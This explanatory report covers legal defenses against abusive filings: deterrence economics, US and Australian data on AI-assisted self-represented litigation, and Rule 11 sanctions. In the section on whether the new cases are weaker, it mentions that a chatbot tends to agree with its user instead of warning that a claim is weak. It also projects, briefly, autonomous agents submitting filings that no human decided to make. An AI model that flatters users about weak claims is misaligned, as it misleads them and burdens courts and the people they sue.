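# Legal defenses against abusive lawsuits, complaints and reports, and how they fare against anonymous and automated filers

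## How filings become weapons and how deterrence is meant to work

Abusive filing is the use of a lawsuit, complaint, report or notice to harass, silence or wear down another person, whether or not the claim succeeds. It works because some institutions have to act on what people send them. A court dockets a complaint and the defendant must answer it. A licensing board opens a file on a doctor, police send a car, and an online platform takes down a video because it risks liability if it ignores a copyright notice. These are all legal process in a broad sense, meaning formal steps that oblige an institution or an opponent to respond. The filer (whoever submits the document, even under a false name) may spend very little to start this process.

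Judges fine abusive litigants, dismiss their cases, order one side to pay the other's lawyers, and forbid persistent litigants to file without permission. Prosecutors charge people who lie to the police. Some agencies check who is complaining before they act. Most of these defenses rely on the filer having a name, an address and something to lose, and having to spend hours on each document. Language models have reduced that time, and software that files by itself could eventually remove the person from the decision to file. Whether the defenses still work under those conditions depends on how they were meant to deter abuse.

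### What a meritless filing costs its target

Abusive filings take many forms, as these five invented but typical cases show. A developer sues a resident for defamation after she speaks against his project at a planning meeting. He expects to lose, but she has to pay a lawyer by the hour to defend her. This kind of suit is called a SLAPP, a strategic lawsuit against public participation. A man who lost a custody case sues his former wife, then her lawyer, then the judge, each time on the same facts. A restaurant owner reports a competitor to the health inspectorate for an infestation that does not exist. A caller tells police that a gunman is holding hostages at a stranger's address, and armed officers go to the door. A company claims copyright in a critical review of its product to get the hosting platform to remove it.

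In each case, the harm comes before anyone decides whether the claim is true, and a later finding that it was false doesn't undo it. The resident has still paid her lawyer, and the review was still offline during the week people were looking for it.

*A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) explains why a target may pay to settle a claim that both sides know is weak. In its example, the plaintiff spends $25 to file and would spend another $100 to take the case through trial, where he has a 1% chance of winning $1,000. His expected award is only $10, so he would never go through with a trial, but he files anyway and demands $180. If the target ignores the suit, the plaintiff wins the full $1,000 by default judgment, which a court awards when nobody answers. If the target fights, the plaintiff drops the case, but the defense costs the target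 $200, so paying the $180 is cheaper.

In general, such a suit is profitable whenever filing it costs less than both the target's defense and the sum at stake, whether or not the claim has merit.

Rosenberg and Shavell thought that courts could stop only plainly frivolous claims at the start. The target's one fairly inexpensive option is a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case on the complaint alone, and a skilled enough plaintiff can draft a complaint that survives it. After that the target needs evidence, which is expensive. In 1985, when they wrote, the drafting skill this required was a barrier to weak claims. That barrier is now lower. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collected 84 suspected AI-driven surges in demand on public bodies, and in 87% of them the mechanism was the cheap production of legally sophisticated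 text. Some barrier remains, because text that reads like a lawyer's work may still fail on a motion to dismiss, but someone has to read it closely to find out.

A nuisance plaintiff wants a settlement and has wasted his $25 if the target fights, whereas a harasser wants the target to spend the $200 on fighting. Rosenberg and Shavell describe a remedy in which a defendant who expects many nuisance suits refuses to settle any of them and earns a reputation for toughness. That reputation discourages people who want money, but it doesn't discourage a harasser, because fighting every case is what he wants the target to do.

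Their other remedy, preparing the facts common to many suits only once, works better. A defendant who faces 1,000 related suits can spend $20,000 on that preparation and then $50 on each case, for an average of $70 per suit. This helps a large company that faces near-identical claims, but it does little for a private person facing a lawsuit, a licensing complaint and a police report that share only their author.

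### Why the defenses are mild and mostly come late

Constitutional law is an obstacle to the simplest protection, which would be to refuse suspicious filings when they arrive. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects the right to petition the government for a redress of grievances, and the Supreme Court held in *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972) that this right includes access to the courts. In *Bill Johnson's Restaurants v. NLRB* (1983), the Court said that the right does not cover baseless litigation, but it refused to let a federal agency halt a lawsuit merely because the plaintiff had brought it to retaliate. A suit with a reasonable basis is therefore protected even if its motive is bad.

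Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Golder v. United Kingdom* (1975) that this guarantee would mean little without a right to bring a case before a tribunal. States may restrict access, but under *Ashingdane v. United Kingdom* (1985) a restriction must pursue a legitimate aim, be proportionate to it, and leave the essence of the right intact.

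An honest claim and an abusive one can also look the same when they are filed. In another of Rosenberg and Shavell's examples, a plaintiff has a 70% chance of winning $300 but would spend $250 on litigation. His expected award is $210, so he too would drop the case rather than try it. He is probably in the right, but a gatekeeper who turned away everyone unwilling to go to trial would turn him away along with the nuisance plaintiff. Honest plaintiffs could also be turned away because they are angry, because their story sounds unlikely, or because their claim is clumsily drafted, which is common among self-represented litigants (people who appear without a lawyer, "pro se" in American usage).

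Most of the defenses are penalties imposed after the fact. The institution receives the filing, the target responds, and the filer faces a penalty only if someone eventually judges the filing abusive. Some checks apply at filing, before anyone has to respond, but legislators and courts have kept them light: a fee, a form, sometimes proof of identity. The system therefore lets the first abusive filing through and relies on the threat of punishment to deter most of the others.

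### The deterrence calculation

The standard account of deterrence comes from the economist Gary Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). Becker assumed that a person commits an offense when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring in some other activity. This explains offending by differences in people's costs and benefits, without a special theory of criminal character. Enforcement works by changing the costs.

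For filings, the idea fits into one inequality. A person files when

B > c + p·q·S

- B is the benefit of filing. For a harasser it is the harm done to the target, at whatever value the harasser puts on it.
- c is the cost of preparing and submitting the document, in money and effort.
- p is the chance that someone imposes a penalty.
- q is the chance that the penalty, once imposed, reaches the person responsible.
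- S is what can be collected from that person.

The expected penalty is p·q·S. Suppose a judge fines half of all abusive filers, half of those fined can be traced, and each of those traced pays $3,000. The expected penalty is then 0.5 × 0.5 × $3,000, or $750, so a filer for whom the suit is worth $1,000 after costs still goes ahead.

Becker worked with only two of these terms, the probability of conviction and the size of the punishment. He reasoned that if offenders respond only to the product of the two, a government should catch very few and punish those few very hard, because catching people is expensive and raising a fine costs almost nothing. But he also noted that people with judicial experience commonly say a change in the probability of punishment affects behavior more than a change in its severity, and the American crime data he cited pointed the same way. This is unwelcome for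 a busy court, because raising the probability of punishment takes more of judges' time than raising its severity.

A filer's assets also limit how severe a fine can be. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people who cause more harm than they could ever pay for. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as he would one of $30,000, because he cannot lose more than he has. Lawyers call a person with nothing to collect judgment-proof. In Shavell's model, which concerns accidents, people with low enough assets take no care under strict liability. The same reasoning applies to deliberate filing. S is the fine or the filer's assets, whichever is smaller, so a larger fine changes nothing for a filer with no assets. Jail can still deter him, because imprisonment has what Becker treats as a money equivalent for the prisoner, even if he has no money. But civil courts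 seldom jail people for bad pleadings, and imprisonment, unlike a fine, costs the public money.

The term q is separate because a filer nobody can find is a different problem from a filer who cannot pay. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, criticize earlier work for lumping the two together. The expected penalty shrinks proportionally when some wrongdoers never come before a court, whereas a wrongdoer's poverty caps the penalty. The usual remedy for the first problem is to punish those who do get caught more heavily. If courts reach one filer in three, a fine of $9,000 deters a risk-neutral filer as well as a certain fine of $3,000 would. But the larger fine soon reaches the cap, since a filer with $4,000 can't pay $9,000, and no fine deters if q is zero.

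This account of deterrence assumes that filers weigh the consequences, and some of the most persistent litigants plainly don't. A person convinced that he has been greatly wronged may file at a loss for years, and may even welcome a sanctions hearing as another chance to be heard. *When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005), a report for the US Department of Justice, argues that deterrence can have some effect even if offenders aren't strictly rational, as long as people are on average somewhat less likely to offend when punishment becomes more likely or more severe. Kleiman adds that severe penalties that arrive late and almost at random work poorly on impulsive and ill-informed people. A fine imposed at the end of a long lawsuit fits that description.

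### When enforcement runs out of hours

So far p has been a fixed number, but in practice it depends on how many other people are misbehaving, because judges and investigators have limited time. When offenses rise faster than the resources for punishing them, the risk of punishment for each offense falls, which makes offending more attractive and leads to still more offenses. Kleiman calls this effect "enforcement swamping."

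He illustrates this with a parking lot. A thousand commuters can each pay $10 a day to park legally or risk a $30 ticket, and the one attendant can write 100 tickets a day. If everyone parks illegally, each driver has a one-in-ten chance of a ticket, so the expected cost is $3 and no one has a reason to change. If nearly everyone parks legally, the few who don't are certain to pay $30, and they soon stop. Both situations are stable under the same rules, fine and attendant. With these figures, the tipping point between them is 300 illegal parkers.

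The same arithmetic applies to courts that punish abusive filings. A hypothetical court can hold 100 sanctions hearings a year, each ending in a $3,000 fine.

| Abusive filings a year | p | q | Collectable (S) | Expected penalty per filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 100% | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 100% | $3,000 | $150 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 20% | $3,000 | $30 |
| 2,000 | 5% | 100% | $500 | $25 |
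| Any number | Any | 0% | Any | $0 |

The first two rows differ only in volume. The court is as strict as before, but the expected penalty has fallen by 90%. To raise it back to $1,500, the court would have to hold 1,000 hearings a year or fine each filer $30,000, which many filers could not pay.

In this example, cheaper drafting raises the gain from an abusive filing and lowers the number of filings at which the fine stops deterring. Suppose an abusive filing is worth $1,000 to the person who makes it and costs $400 to prepare, a net gain of $600. The fine then deters as long as there are fewer than 500 such filings a year. If the cost of preparation drops to $50, the net gain rises to $950 and the threshold falls to about 316. In a court with 400 abusive filings a year, the fine would no longer deter, even though neither the rules nor the number of filings had changed. Schmitz and colleagues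 likewise argue that the cost and trouble of filing have kept vexatious litigants, people who bring large numbers of meritless claims, rare enough for courts to deal with them one at a time. Filings have risen in several court systems since 2022, but the increase alone does not show how much of it is due to AI or how much is abusive.

Kleiman is fairly hopeful about swamped systems because they can concentrate their enforcement. A parking attendant who can write only 100 tickets should start at the front of the lot every day and ticket every car there. Once those drivers quickly learn that punishment is certain and begin to pay, the attendant can move back row by row until the whole lot complies, without writing any extra tickets. Courts can concentrate enforcement in a similar way with a vexatious-litigant order (called a filing injunction in US federal courts), which stops one named person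 from filing without a judge's permission.

This remedy works only if the people singled out can tell that they have been, and if offenders do not coordinate. Kleiman concedes that if all thousand commuters agreed to park illegally on the same day, they would swamp the attendant again, but he discounts the risk because real offenders rarely organize this way. However, one person directing software can file under a thousand names without coordinating with anyone. A court also cannot concentrate on that person until it has worked out that the filings share a source. This is a problem of attribution, which means establishing who is responsible for a filing well enough to act against them.

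### Three kinds of filer, four questions

The named filer using AI is a real person who signs their real name and drafts with a chatbot. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns such filers. In almost every case that Schmitz and colleagues collected, people generated text with a language model and handled the rest of the submission by hand, and most appeared to be acting in good faith. Similarly, *The New Pro Se* (2026), a study of US federal civil complaints, reports that complaints flagged as AI-written were substantially more likely than the others to come from people with no earlier filing on record, which weakens the theory that a few serial litigants are behind them. For the named filer, c has fallen, while q is about as high as ever.

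A hidden operator is a person or group directing automated filings under false, borrowed or stolen names. Here q is close to zero unless an investigator identifies the operator. Evidence of such operators is thin. Schmitz and colleagues found a few organized hostile campaigns, notably mass freedom-of-information requests and mass challenges to voter registrations, but a group can file in bulk without hiding behind invented people. Successful disguises would also be hard to detect in the statistics, because an operator who used a new name each time would appear in court records as a series of first-time filers.

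With an autonomous agent, an AI system submits a filing that no human decided to make. This case is mostly a projection. Schmitz and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that even the autonomous use of government websites was "not yet evident" in their data. The absence of cases is weak evidence, because they admit that their method favors what officials can notice, and a form completed by software may look just like one completed by a person. The inequality also fits this filer badly, because it assumes that somebody weighs the penalty before filing. A penalty can still influence the person who set the system running, but only if that person foresees that it might file and expects a court to trace the filing back to them.

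Four questions, put to each defense in turn, bring out what it relies on.

- Does it need a true name? A fine or a filing ban against an invented person binds nobody. This is the term q.
- Does it need assets or liberty to lose? If so, it fails against a judgment-proof filer who faces no realistic prospect of jail, and software has neither to begin with. This is S.
- Does it need a guilty state of mind? Crimes of false reporting generally require that the person knew the report was false. Someone who believed a chatbot's account of the law may not have known, and where an agent acted alone there may be no person who knew anything about the report. Without that proof there is no penalty, so p falls.
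- Does it need staff time for each filing? Then volume alone can defeat it, even if every filer is honest about who they are and able to pay. This is p again, by way of the court's 100 hearings.

A filing fee, for example, doesn't require anyone to identify the filer or prove bad intent, and it takes almost no staff time. It raises c, the only cost in the inequality that a filer bears even if never caught. But honest filers must pay it too, and it burdens the poor most.

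## What AI has done to the volume of filings so far

The best figures on AI and court filings come from the US federal courts, which keep detailed records of every civil case. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million civil cases going back to fiscal 2005, along with 46 million docket entries matched to those cases. A docket entry is one line in a case's official log, such as a motion, a reply or a judge's order. *The New Pro Se*, by Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami, covers about 2.8 million filings from fiscal 2008 to 2025. Both studies exclude prisoners' cases.

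### The rise in US federal courts

For most of two decades, people without lawyers accounted for about 11% of these cases. By Shah and Levy's count, the share reached 16.8% in fiscal 2025. *The New Pro Se*, which counts only plaintiffs, finds that the share rose from 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to 16.94% after it, and had reached 22.3% by the last quarter of fiscal 2025.

The table gives Shah and Levy's figures. The filing counts and shares are for fiscal years, while the AI-text figures are for calendar years and start in 2019.

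| Period | Self-represented filings | Share of civil filings | Sampled complaints with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2023 | 23,210 a year on average | about 11% | 0.1% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | – | – | 18.0% |

The self-represented share did not clearly jump when ChatGPT came out, but it began to grow faster. *The New Pro Se* reports that the share had been growing by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release, and grew by about 3 points a year afterwards. One would expect a slow start and then a steep climb if people were gradually discovering a useful tool.

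Nearly all the growth comes from self-represented plaintiffs. Shah and Levy count 19,705 cases a year with a self-represented plaintiff before AI and 39,167 in fiscal 2025, while cases with a self-represented defendant fell slightly. Filings by people with lawyers stayed roughly level, so there is no clear sign that many plaintiffs were dropping their lawyers. Many of the new plaintiffs might not have sued without a chatbot's help, although the data can't confirm this.

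Shah and Levy found that the growth is also concentrated in case types where self-representation was already common before 2022. The self-represented share rose sharply in areas such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, but barely moved in areas such as patents and product liability. A civil rights plaintiff's main task at the start is to write a clear account of what happened, which a chatbot can help with, while a patent plaintiff needs expert witnesses and months of evidence-gathering. The growth is geographically widespread, with all but six states having more self-represented filings in fiscal 2025 than in their busiest year before AI.

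### More paper in each case

The number of cases understates the extra work. Shah and Levy counted docket entries in the first 180 days of each case, using the 54 of 94 federal districts with complete data. By the second quarter of 2025, the total from self-represented cases was 158% above its pre-AI average in each court. Most of the increase came from the larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3. In cases with lawyers, they rose from 18.2 to 22.5, so lawyers seem to be writing more as well.

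Even if every one of those filings is honest, they add to the risk of enforcement swamping, because only Congress can add federal judges.

Self-represented cases filed since 2023 end about as quickly as those filed between 2015 and 2019, so by that measure the courts have kept pace so far. Futurism's *MIT Expert Warns Courts "Will Basically Have to Grind to a Halt"* reported Shah's prediction that courts will come to a standstill if they can't manage the increase, but his own data don't yet show this happening. Case length is a poor measure of strain, though, because judges might be working longer hours or reading each document less carefully.

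### How the studies detect AI text

Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints at random from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial detector that estimates whether a text came from a language model. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 66 of the 800 from 2023 to 2026.

The 18% figure for early 2026 comes from a sample that mixes complaints by self-represented litigants with those drafted by lawyers, so it doesn't measure the proportion of self-represented litigants who use AI. The sample probably contains too few complaints from self-represented people, because the archive relies on uploads from users, who are disproportionately attorneys, journalists and researchers. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, the true figure across all complaints is higher.

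*The New Pro Se* instead examined 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and a mixed category called "other statutory." It scored each complaint on three features that earlier research had linked to AI writing: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. It then flagged complaints with high combined scores. Some people wrote this way before chatbots existed, so the study subtracted the earlier rate of high scores. That left a net 13.9% of the later complaints that weren't written on a court form. The method is easy to inspect, but it can't establish that any particular complaint came from a chatbot.

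### Whether the new cases are weaker

The two studies seem to disagree about the quality of the new cases. Shah and Levy found that outcomes hardly changed. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, the share that judges dismissed went from about 60% to 63%, and the share that settled from about 20% to 23%. Clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%.

*The New Pro Se* found that judges dismissed 61.1% of flagged complaints, compared with 53.6% of unflagged ones from the same period. 47.8% of flagged cases ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39.0% of the others. Plaintiffs won slightly less often in flagged cases, but there were too few judgments for that difference to mean much.

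Both results can be true because Shah and Levy compared all self-represented cases before and after AI, whereas Cohen-Sasson compared two groups within the later period. About one in six of the closed cases in his comparison were flagged. If a sixth of cases have a dismissal rate 7.5 points higher than the rest, the overall rate rises by little more than one point, which would be hard to notice in a before-and-after comparison. Both studies also rely on cases that have ended, and many recent ones are still open.

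The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.01 legal citations per thousand words against 4.40 in the others. But federal judges assess whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible, and extra citations don't help with that. Cohen-Sasson suggested another explanation in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Drafting a complaint used to take enough work to deter people, and a lawyer might have warned them that their case was weak. A chatbot removes most of the work and tends to agree with its user. The flag may also mainly catch people who pasted in a chatbot's text with little editing, and miss careful users.

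### How much of the increase is due to AI

Neither study proves that AI caused the increase. Shah and Levy acknowledge this, noting that everyone got access to the models at the same time, which left no group without AI for comparison. Their evidence is the long stability before 2022 and how closely the later pattern fits what AI is good at.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they ignored other explanations. In 2021, before ChatGPT, filings had already begun to recover from a pandemic dip. Household debt was also rising, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. The response also notes that self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, when AI could not have been responsible. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse much the same, but put the rise at nearly 13% from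 2007 to 2013, so the size of the recession's effect is unclear.

The debt explanation doesn't fit the federal data well. If lawsuits over unpaid bills were the main cause, the number of self-represented defendants should have gone up, but it went down. Hardship could still push people to file their own cases, for example after losing a job or a home. Georgetown Law also blames the Trump administration's retreat from consumer and civil rights enforcement, which may have left people to sue for themselves. That could explain some of the jump in 2025, but filings were already well above their old level in fiscal 2024.

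The response also objects that the benchmark for Pangram didn't include legal text, that AI detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language, and that paraphrasing can defeat them. The detector flagged only one of 800 older complaints, which largely answers the first objection because those were real court documents. It is weaker evidence about second-language writers, because lawyers probably drafted much of the sample. If litigants paraphrase chatbot text, the detector would miss some of it and the true share would be higher. None of these problems easily explains a rise from 1% to 18% with the same detector.

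Georgetown Law also objects that Shah and Levy unfairly describe self-represented litigants as a burden on the courts. These people may have had no other affordable help, and companies with lawyers also file in bulk, especially to collect debts. The objection to the language is reasonable, but the extra docket entries still take up court time, whoever is to blame.

### What judges report

Judges who spoke to Law360 in late 2026 mostly described more work. Judge Wilson, who sits in a Washington state court, said that unrepresented litigants used to file one or two motions each and can now file ten in 20 minutes. She described one document, probably from a chatbot, that cited the law accurately but had nothing to do with the case.

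Renée Marie Bumb, chief judge of the federal district court in New Jersey, said self-represented filings there were up more than 80% from 2024. Many contain sophisticated arguments but overlook basic questions, such as whether the deadline for suing has passed. Wendy Beetlestone, chief judge of the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, has seen AI-written replies that explained why the plaintiff's own case should fail.

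James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., was more positive. Self-represented filings in his court have doubled since 2019, but he hasn't noticed a significant increase on his own docket. He finds AI has made the pleadings more coherent, though sometimes longer and more convoluted. The only invented citations he has seen came from lawyers.

The other side's costs can rise too. Some lawyers told Futurism that large numbers of AI-written motions had pushed clients' bills from a few thousand dollars to tens of thousands. These are individual accounts from lawyers with an interest in the cases, but the harm they describe is the same harm a nuisance suit causes, whether or not the filer intends it.

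### Similar increases in Australia

The Federal Court of Australia has seen a comparable rise. Its chief justice, Mortimer (2026), reports in *Litigants in person and the Administration of Justice* that the court assigned judges 405 matters brought by self-represented people in 2025, up from 247 in 2024. Among these, employment cases tripled from 19 to 57. EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026) gives higher figures, with 861 proceedings in the 2025–26 fiscal year, up from 477 the year before. The two sources also differ on how many such cases were open in December 2025, so they probably count cases differently.

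Mortimer also gives a rough indication of how many filings were bad. The court's registrars can refuse documents they consider frivolous, vexatious or an abuse of process. Total refusals, most of them on these grounds, rose from 80 in 2023 to 143 in 2024 and 244 in 2025. But refused filers often ask for a review, which makes more work for the court.

Australian researchers writing in the Hindustan Times say that a high proportion of the increase consists of appeals by people who had already lost in a lower court or tribunal. AI may be helping people appeal cases they have lost as well as start new ones.

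Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles workplace disputes, estimates that its workload has grown by 70% in three years and attributes part of the growth to AI tools, according to The Next Web's *Australia’s workplace tribunal says AI-assisted claims have helped drive a 70% workload*. The estimate doesn't separate AI's share from other causes. The Federal Court has opened its records to university researchers to find out why people appear without lawyers, as Lawyers Weekly's *Federal court wants to know what drives unrepresented litigants* reported.

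### Who is filing

Here too, almost all the evidence is about named people, many of them with honest claims. In *The New Pro Se*, first-time filers made up 79.4% of flagged complaints and 70.2% of the others, though "first-time" means only that the name was new to the sample. In Australia, Mortimer's staff classified half of the self-represented matters before the court as brought by first-time litigants and only 3% as involving vexatious litigants. Abuse has probably grown too, since some American states have added many more people to their lists of vexatious litigants since 2022. But total filings are a poor measure of abuse.

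The new filers may also be better able to pay a fine than earlier ones. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which lets poor people file without prepaying the fee, fell from 42.3% to 35.9% after ChatGPT's release. But this figure covers all self-represented plaintiffs, and flagged complaints were no less likely than others to come with a waiver.

The use of AI reveals little about a filer's purpose, as two plaintiffs show. Nan Zhong sued four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He drafted the complaints with AI because none of the roughly 80 lawyers and organizations he had approached would take the cases. He told Law360 Pulse that he had partly defeated a motion to dismiss. Donald Sauve sued his former wife, her lawyer and a state judge, and the court dismissed his handwritten complaint within a month. He returned three months later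 with 50 additional filings prepared using ChatGPT and Claude, according to Thubron's *People without lawyers are using AI to flood courts with lawsuits*. The court dismissed that case too, but only after staff had read and entered every document.

Even a sudden surge of similar filings may be legitimate. Self-represented cases in the federal court in Vermont rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Shah and Levy traced nearly all the increase to immigrants who were asking the court to make the government decide their long-delayed applications. They had shared instructions online, including advice to draft the papers with AI and to file in Vermont, where the court was small and quick. A filter that treated near-identical complaints as a sign of abuse would have flagged all of these cases, though each came from someone with a real application and grievance.

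Neither study reports a hidden operator or an autonomous agent filing in court, and none of the judges whom Law360 quoted described one. But neither study looked for either. A text detector can suggest that a chatbot wrote a complaint, but it can't show who submitted it or whether a person decided to file it. Shah and Levy's records contain only last names, so it is hard to tell even whether two cases came from the same person.

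## Sanctions for frivolous court filings

US federal courts deal with a bad filing mainly by punishing the person who signed it, usually under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which covers both lawyers and self-represented litigants. These penalties, called sanctions, range from a reprimand to a fine or the loss of the case.

### What a signature certifies

A lawyer must sign every complaint, motion or other paper, or the party must sign it personally if they have no lawyer. The signer must also give an address, an email address and a phone number. The clerk has to accept an unsigned paper, and the court strikes it (removes it from the case) only if the filer doesn't promptly sign it.

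Anyone who presents a paper to the court certifies four things about it, to the best of their knowledge and after a reasonable inquiry:

- Its purpose is not improper, for example to harass someone or drive up the cost of the case.
- Its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a nonfrivolous argument for changing the law.
- Its factual claims have evidence behind them, or probably will after further investigation.
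- Its denials of the other side's facts are justified.

The U.S. Supreme Court put this more briefly in *Business Guides v. Chromatic Communications* (1991): "signing denotes merit."

Because the inquiry has to be reasonable, sincerity does not excuse a failure to investigate. The committee that drafts the rule wrote that it wanted to eliminate any "empty-head pure-heart" justification for frivolous arguments. A person who honestly believes a chatbot's summary of the law can still violate Rule 11 by not looking up the cases. Under an earlier version of the rule, signers also expressly certified that they had read the paper. The committee dropped that language in 1993 because it thought the duty to read was obvious.

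Either the opponent or the judge can start the sanctions process. The opponent must send the filer a motion for sanctions, then wait 21 days before filing it with the court. If the filer withdraws or corrects the paper during this period, called the safe harbor, the opponent can't file the motion. The judge can instead issue an order to show cause, which requires the filer to explain why the conduct did not break the rule. There is no safe harbor in this case, but the judge can't impose a fine if the parties settled or the plaintiff dropped the claim before the judge issued the order.

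In both cases the judge must hear the filer's response and explain any sanction in a written order. The sanction may not exceed what is enough to deter the filer, or others in a similar position, from doing the same thing. A fine normally goes to the court. The target can recover legal fees only by asking for them in a motion, and only if the judge thinks the payment is needed for deterrence.

Rule 11 gives the target of a harassing lawsuit limited protection. A defendant usually has 21 days to respond to a complaint, so even if she sends a sanctions motion the day the complaint arrives, her response is due just as the 21-day safe harbor ends. If the plaintiff then withdraws the complaint, the defendant has already paid for the response and the motion, and she can't recover either expense under Rule 11.

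### From mandatory to discretionary sanctions

The original rule dated from the 1930s, and by 1983 the drafting committee had concluded that it did not deter abuse. Judges were unsure when to use it and reluctant to punish. The committee rewrote the rule to require judges to impose a sanction whenever they found a violation, willful or not. Most of these sanctions were orders to pay the opponent's legal fees, which gave opponents a reason to seek sanctions.

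Lawyers soon complained about the results. Kritzer and Zemans's *Local Legal Culture and the Control of Litigation* lists among the criticisms uneven enforcement and "satellite litigation," disputes over sanctions that took time away from the case itself.

The Federal Judicial Center's *Special issue on Rule 11* (1991) tested these complaints. The Center, the federal courts' research agency, searched 55,328 cases in five districts and estimated that sanctions came up in 2% to 3% of them. Enforcement did vary between judges. One Arizona judge imposed no sanctions in any Rule 11 ruling, while another imposed them in 57%. Fee awards were modest, with a median between $1,000 and $3,776 depending on the district.

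The Federal Judicial Center also surveyed every federal district judge, and 564 completed the questionnaire. Most thought the rule moderately effective at deterring groundless papers but considered other methods of handling them more effective. Of those who weighed the rule's benefits against the time it took, 72% thought it worthwhile. According to the Center's *Final Report on Rule 11 to the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*, a fifth of the judges believed that a request for sanctions hindered settlement more often than not, and 38% believed that at least half of these requests were themselves groundless.

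The committee revised the rule again in 1993. The new version let judges decide whether to punish a violation, added the safe harbor, and directed most fines to the court instead of the opponent.

This weakened the threat, but judges did not report more groundless lawsuits afterwards. In *Report of a Survey Concerning Rule 11, Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (Shapard, Cort and colleagues), 40% of judges surveyed in 1995 described groundless litigation as a moderate or larger problem. *Report of a Survey of United States District Judges' Experiences and Views* (Rauma and Willging, 2005) put the figure at 15%. Part of the drop came from newer judges, who saw less of a problem, but even among judges appointed before 1992 the figure was only 21%. Congress was then considering a bill to require sanctions again, and 91% of the judges opposed making them mandatory.

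These surveys measure judges' opinions, and judges can't see the lawsuits that people decided not to file. The 1991 survey covered only cases with lawyers on both sides, and the 2005 survey covered only cases where the plaintiff had a lawyer. The surveys are therefore weak evidence about self-represented plaintiffs, who account for nearly all the recent growth in federal filings. One explanation for the results is that lawyers had other reasons to avoid frivolous filings, so softening one penalty made little difference.

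### Powers outside Rule 11

A federal statute, 28 U.S.C. § 1927, lets a court make a lawyer who drags out a case "unreasonably and vexatiously" personally pay the extra costs and fees that result. It has no safe harbor, and the money goes to the other side. The statute covers anyone "admitted to conduct cases," and appeals courts disagree about whether that includes people who represent themselves. The Ninth Circuit held that it does in *Wages v. IRS* (1990), but the Second Circuit reached the opposite conclusion in *Sassower v. Field* (1992).

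Courts also have an inherent power to punish people who abuse their proceedings, even when no rule or statute authorizes it. In *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld the use of this power to make a party pay nearly $1 million of his opponent's legal costs. The power also covers conduct outside the written filings, which Rule 11 doesn't. But a judge generally has to find bad faith to shift legal fees this way, and bad faith is harder to prove than carelessness.

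In England, the closest counterpart to § 1927 is the wasted costs order, under section 51 of the Senior Courts Act 1981. It makes lawyers pay costs they caused by improper, unreasonable or negligent conduct. English claims must also carry a signed statement of truth, and someone who signs a false one without honestly believing it can face proceedings for contempt of court. A careless signer who honestly believes a false statement is therefore less likely to be held in contempt in England than to be sanctioned under Rule 11 in the United States.

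### One case from warning to fine

A 2025 order in *Lothamer Tax Resolution, Inc. v. Kimmel*, from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, shows how much work imposing a small fine can take. Paul Kimmel was representing himself against a tax firm that had sued him, and he had brought his own claims under a whistleblower protection law.

The firm's lawyers noticed false citations in one of Kimmel's briefs and told the court. The court did its own check and found seven cases that did not exist at the places he cited and eleven that did not contain the words he quoted. In an opinion on August 29, 2025, Chief Judge Hala Jarbou set out these errors and warned Kimmel that he could face sanctions if he did it again.

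Kimmel did it again in two later filings. On November 19, Jarbou ordered him to explain himself, and her order listed 27 problems. Some of the cases he cited were real but did not support his claims, which someone could discover only by reading the cases, not by searching for their names. One had rejected an argument close to the one he cited it for.

Kimmel replied five days later. He admitted some inaccuracies, denied they were intentional, and blamed secondary sources and formatting. The court had to check this reply too and found that it misrepresented another case.

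On December 1, Jarbou issued a 15-page order fining him $2,900. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* reports that this was $100 for each of 29 false citations, since some items on the list contained more than one. The fine per citation would double each time the court had to address the problem again. The money went to the court, not to the firm whose lawyers had found the first errors.

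The process took three months and required the court to check Kimmel's work three times, while a chatbot can produce another brief with 29 false citations in minutes. A simpler case can move faster, but the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Kansas (2026) still needed just over two weeks, an order to show cause, a hearing and a seven-page ruling to deal with false citations in a single motion. In the five districts that the Federal Judicial Center studied, judges who wrote opinions on Rule 11 devoted an average of between 1.2 and 2.5 pages to the rule.

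### Why lawyers have more to lose

A fine is often the smallest part of what a lawyer risks. *In the Matter of Attorney David G. Lutz* (2017), from the same U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, suspended a lawyer for 18 months and ordered him to stop advertising his practice there and to turn away new clients whose cases were likely to end up in that court. Losing 18 months of federal work would cost most lawyers far more than $2,900.

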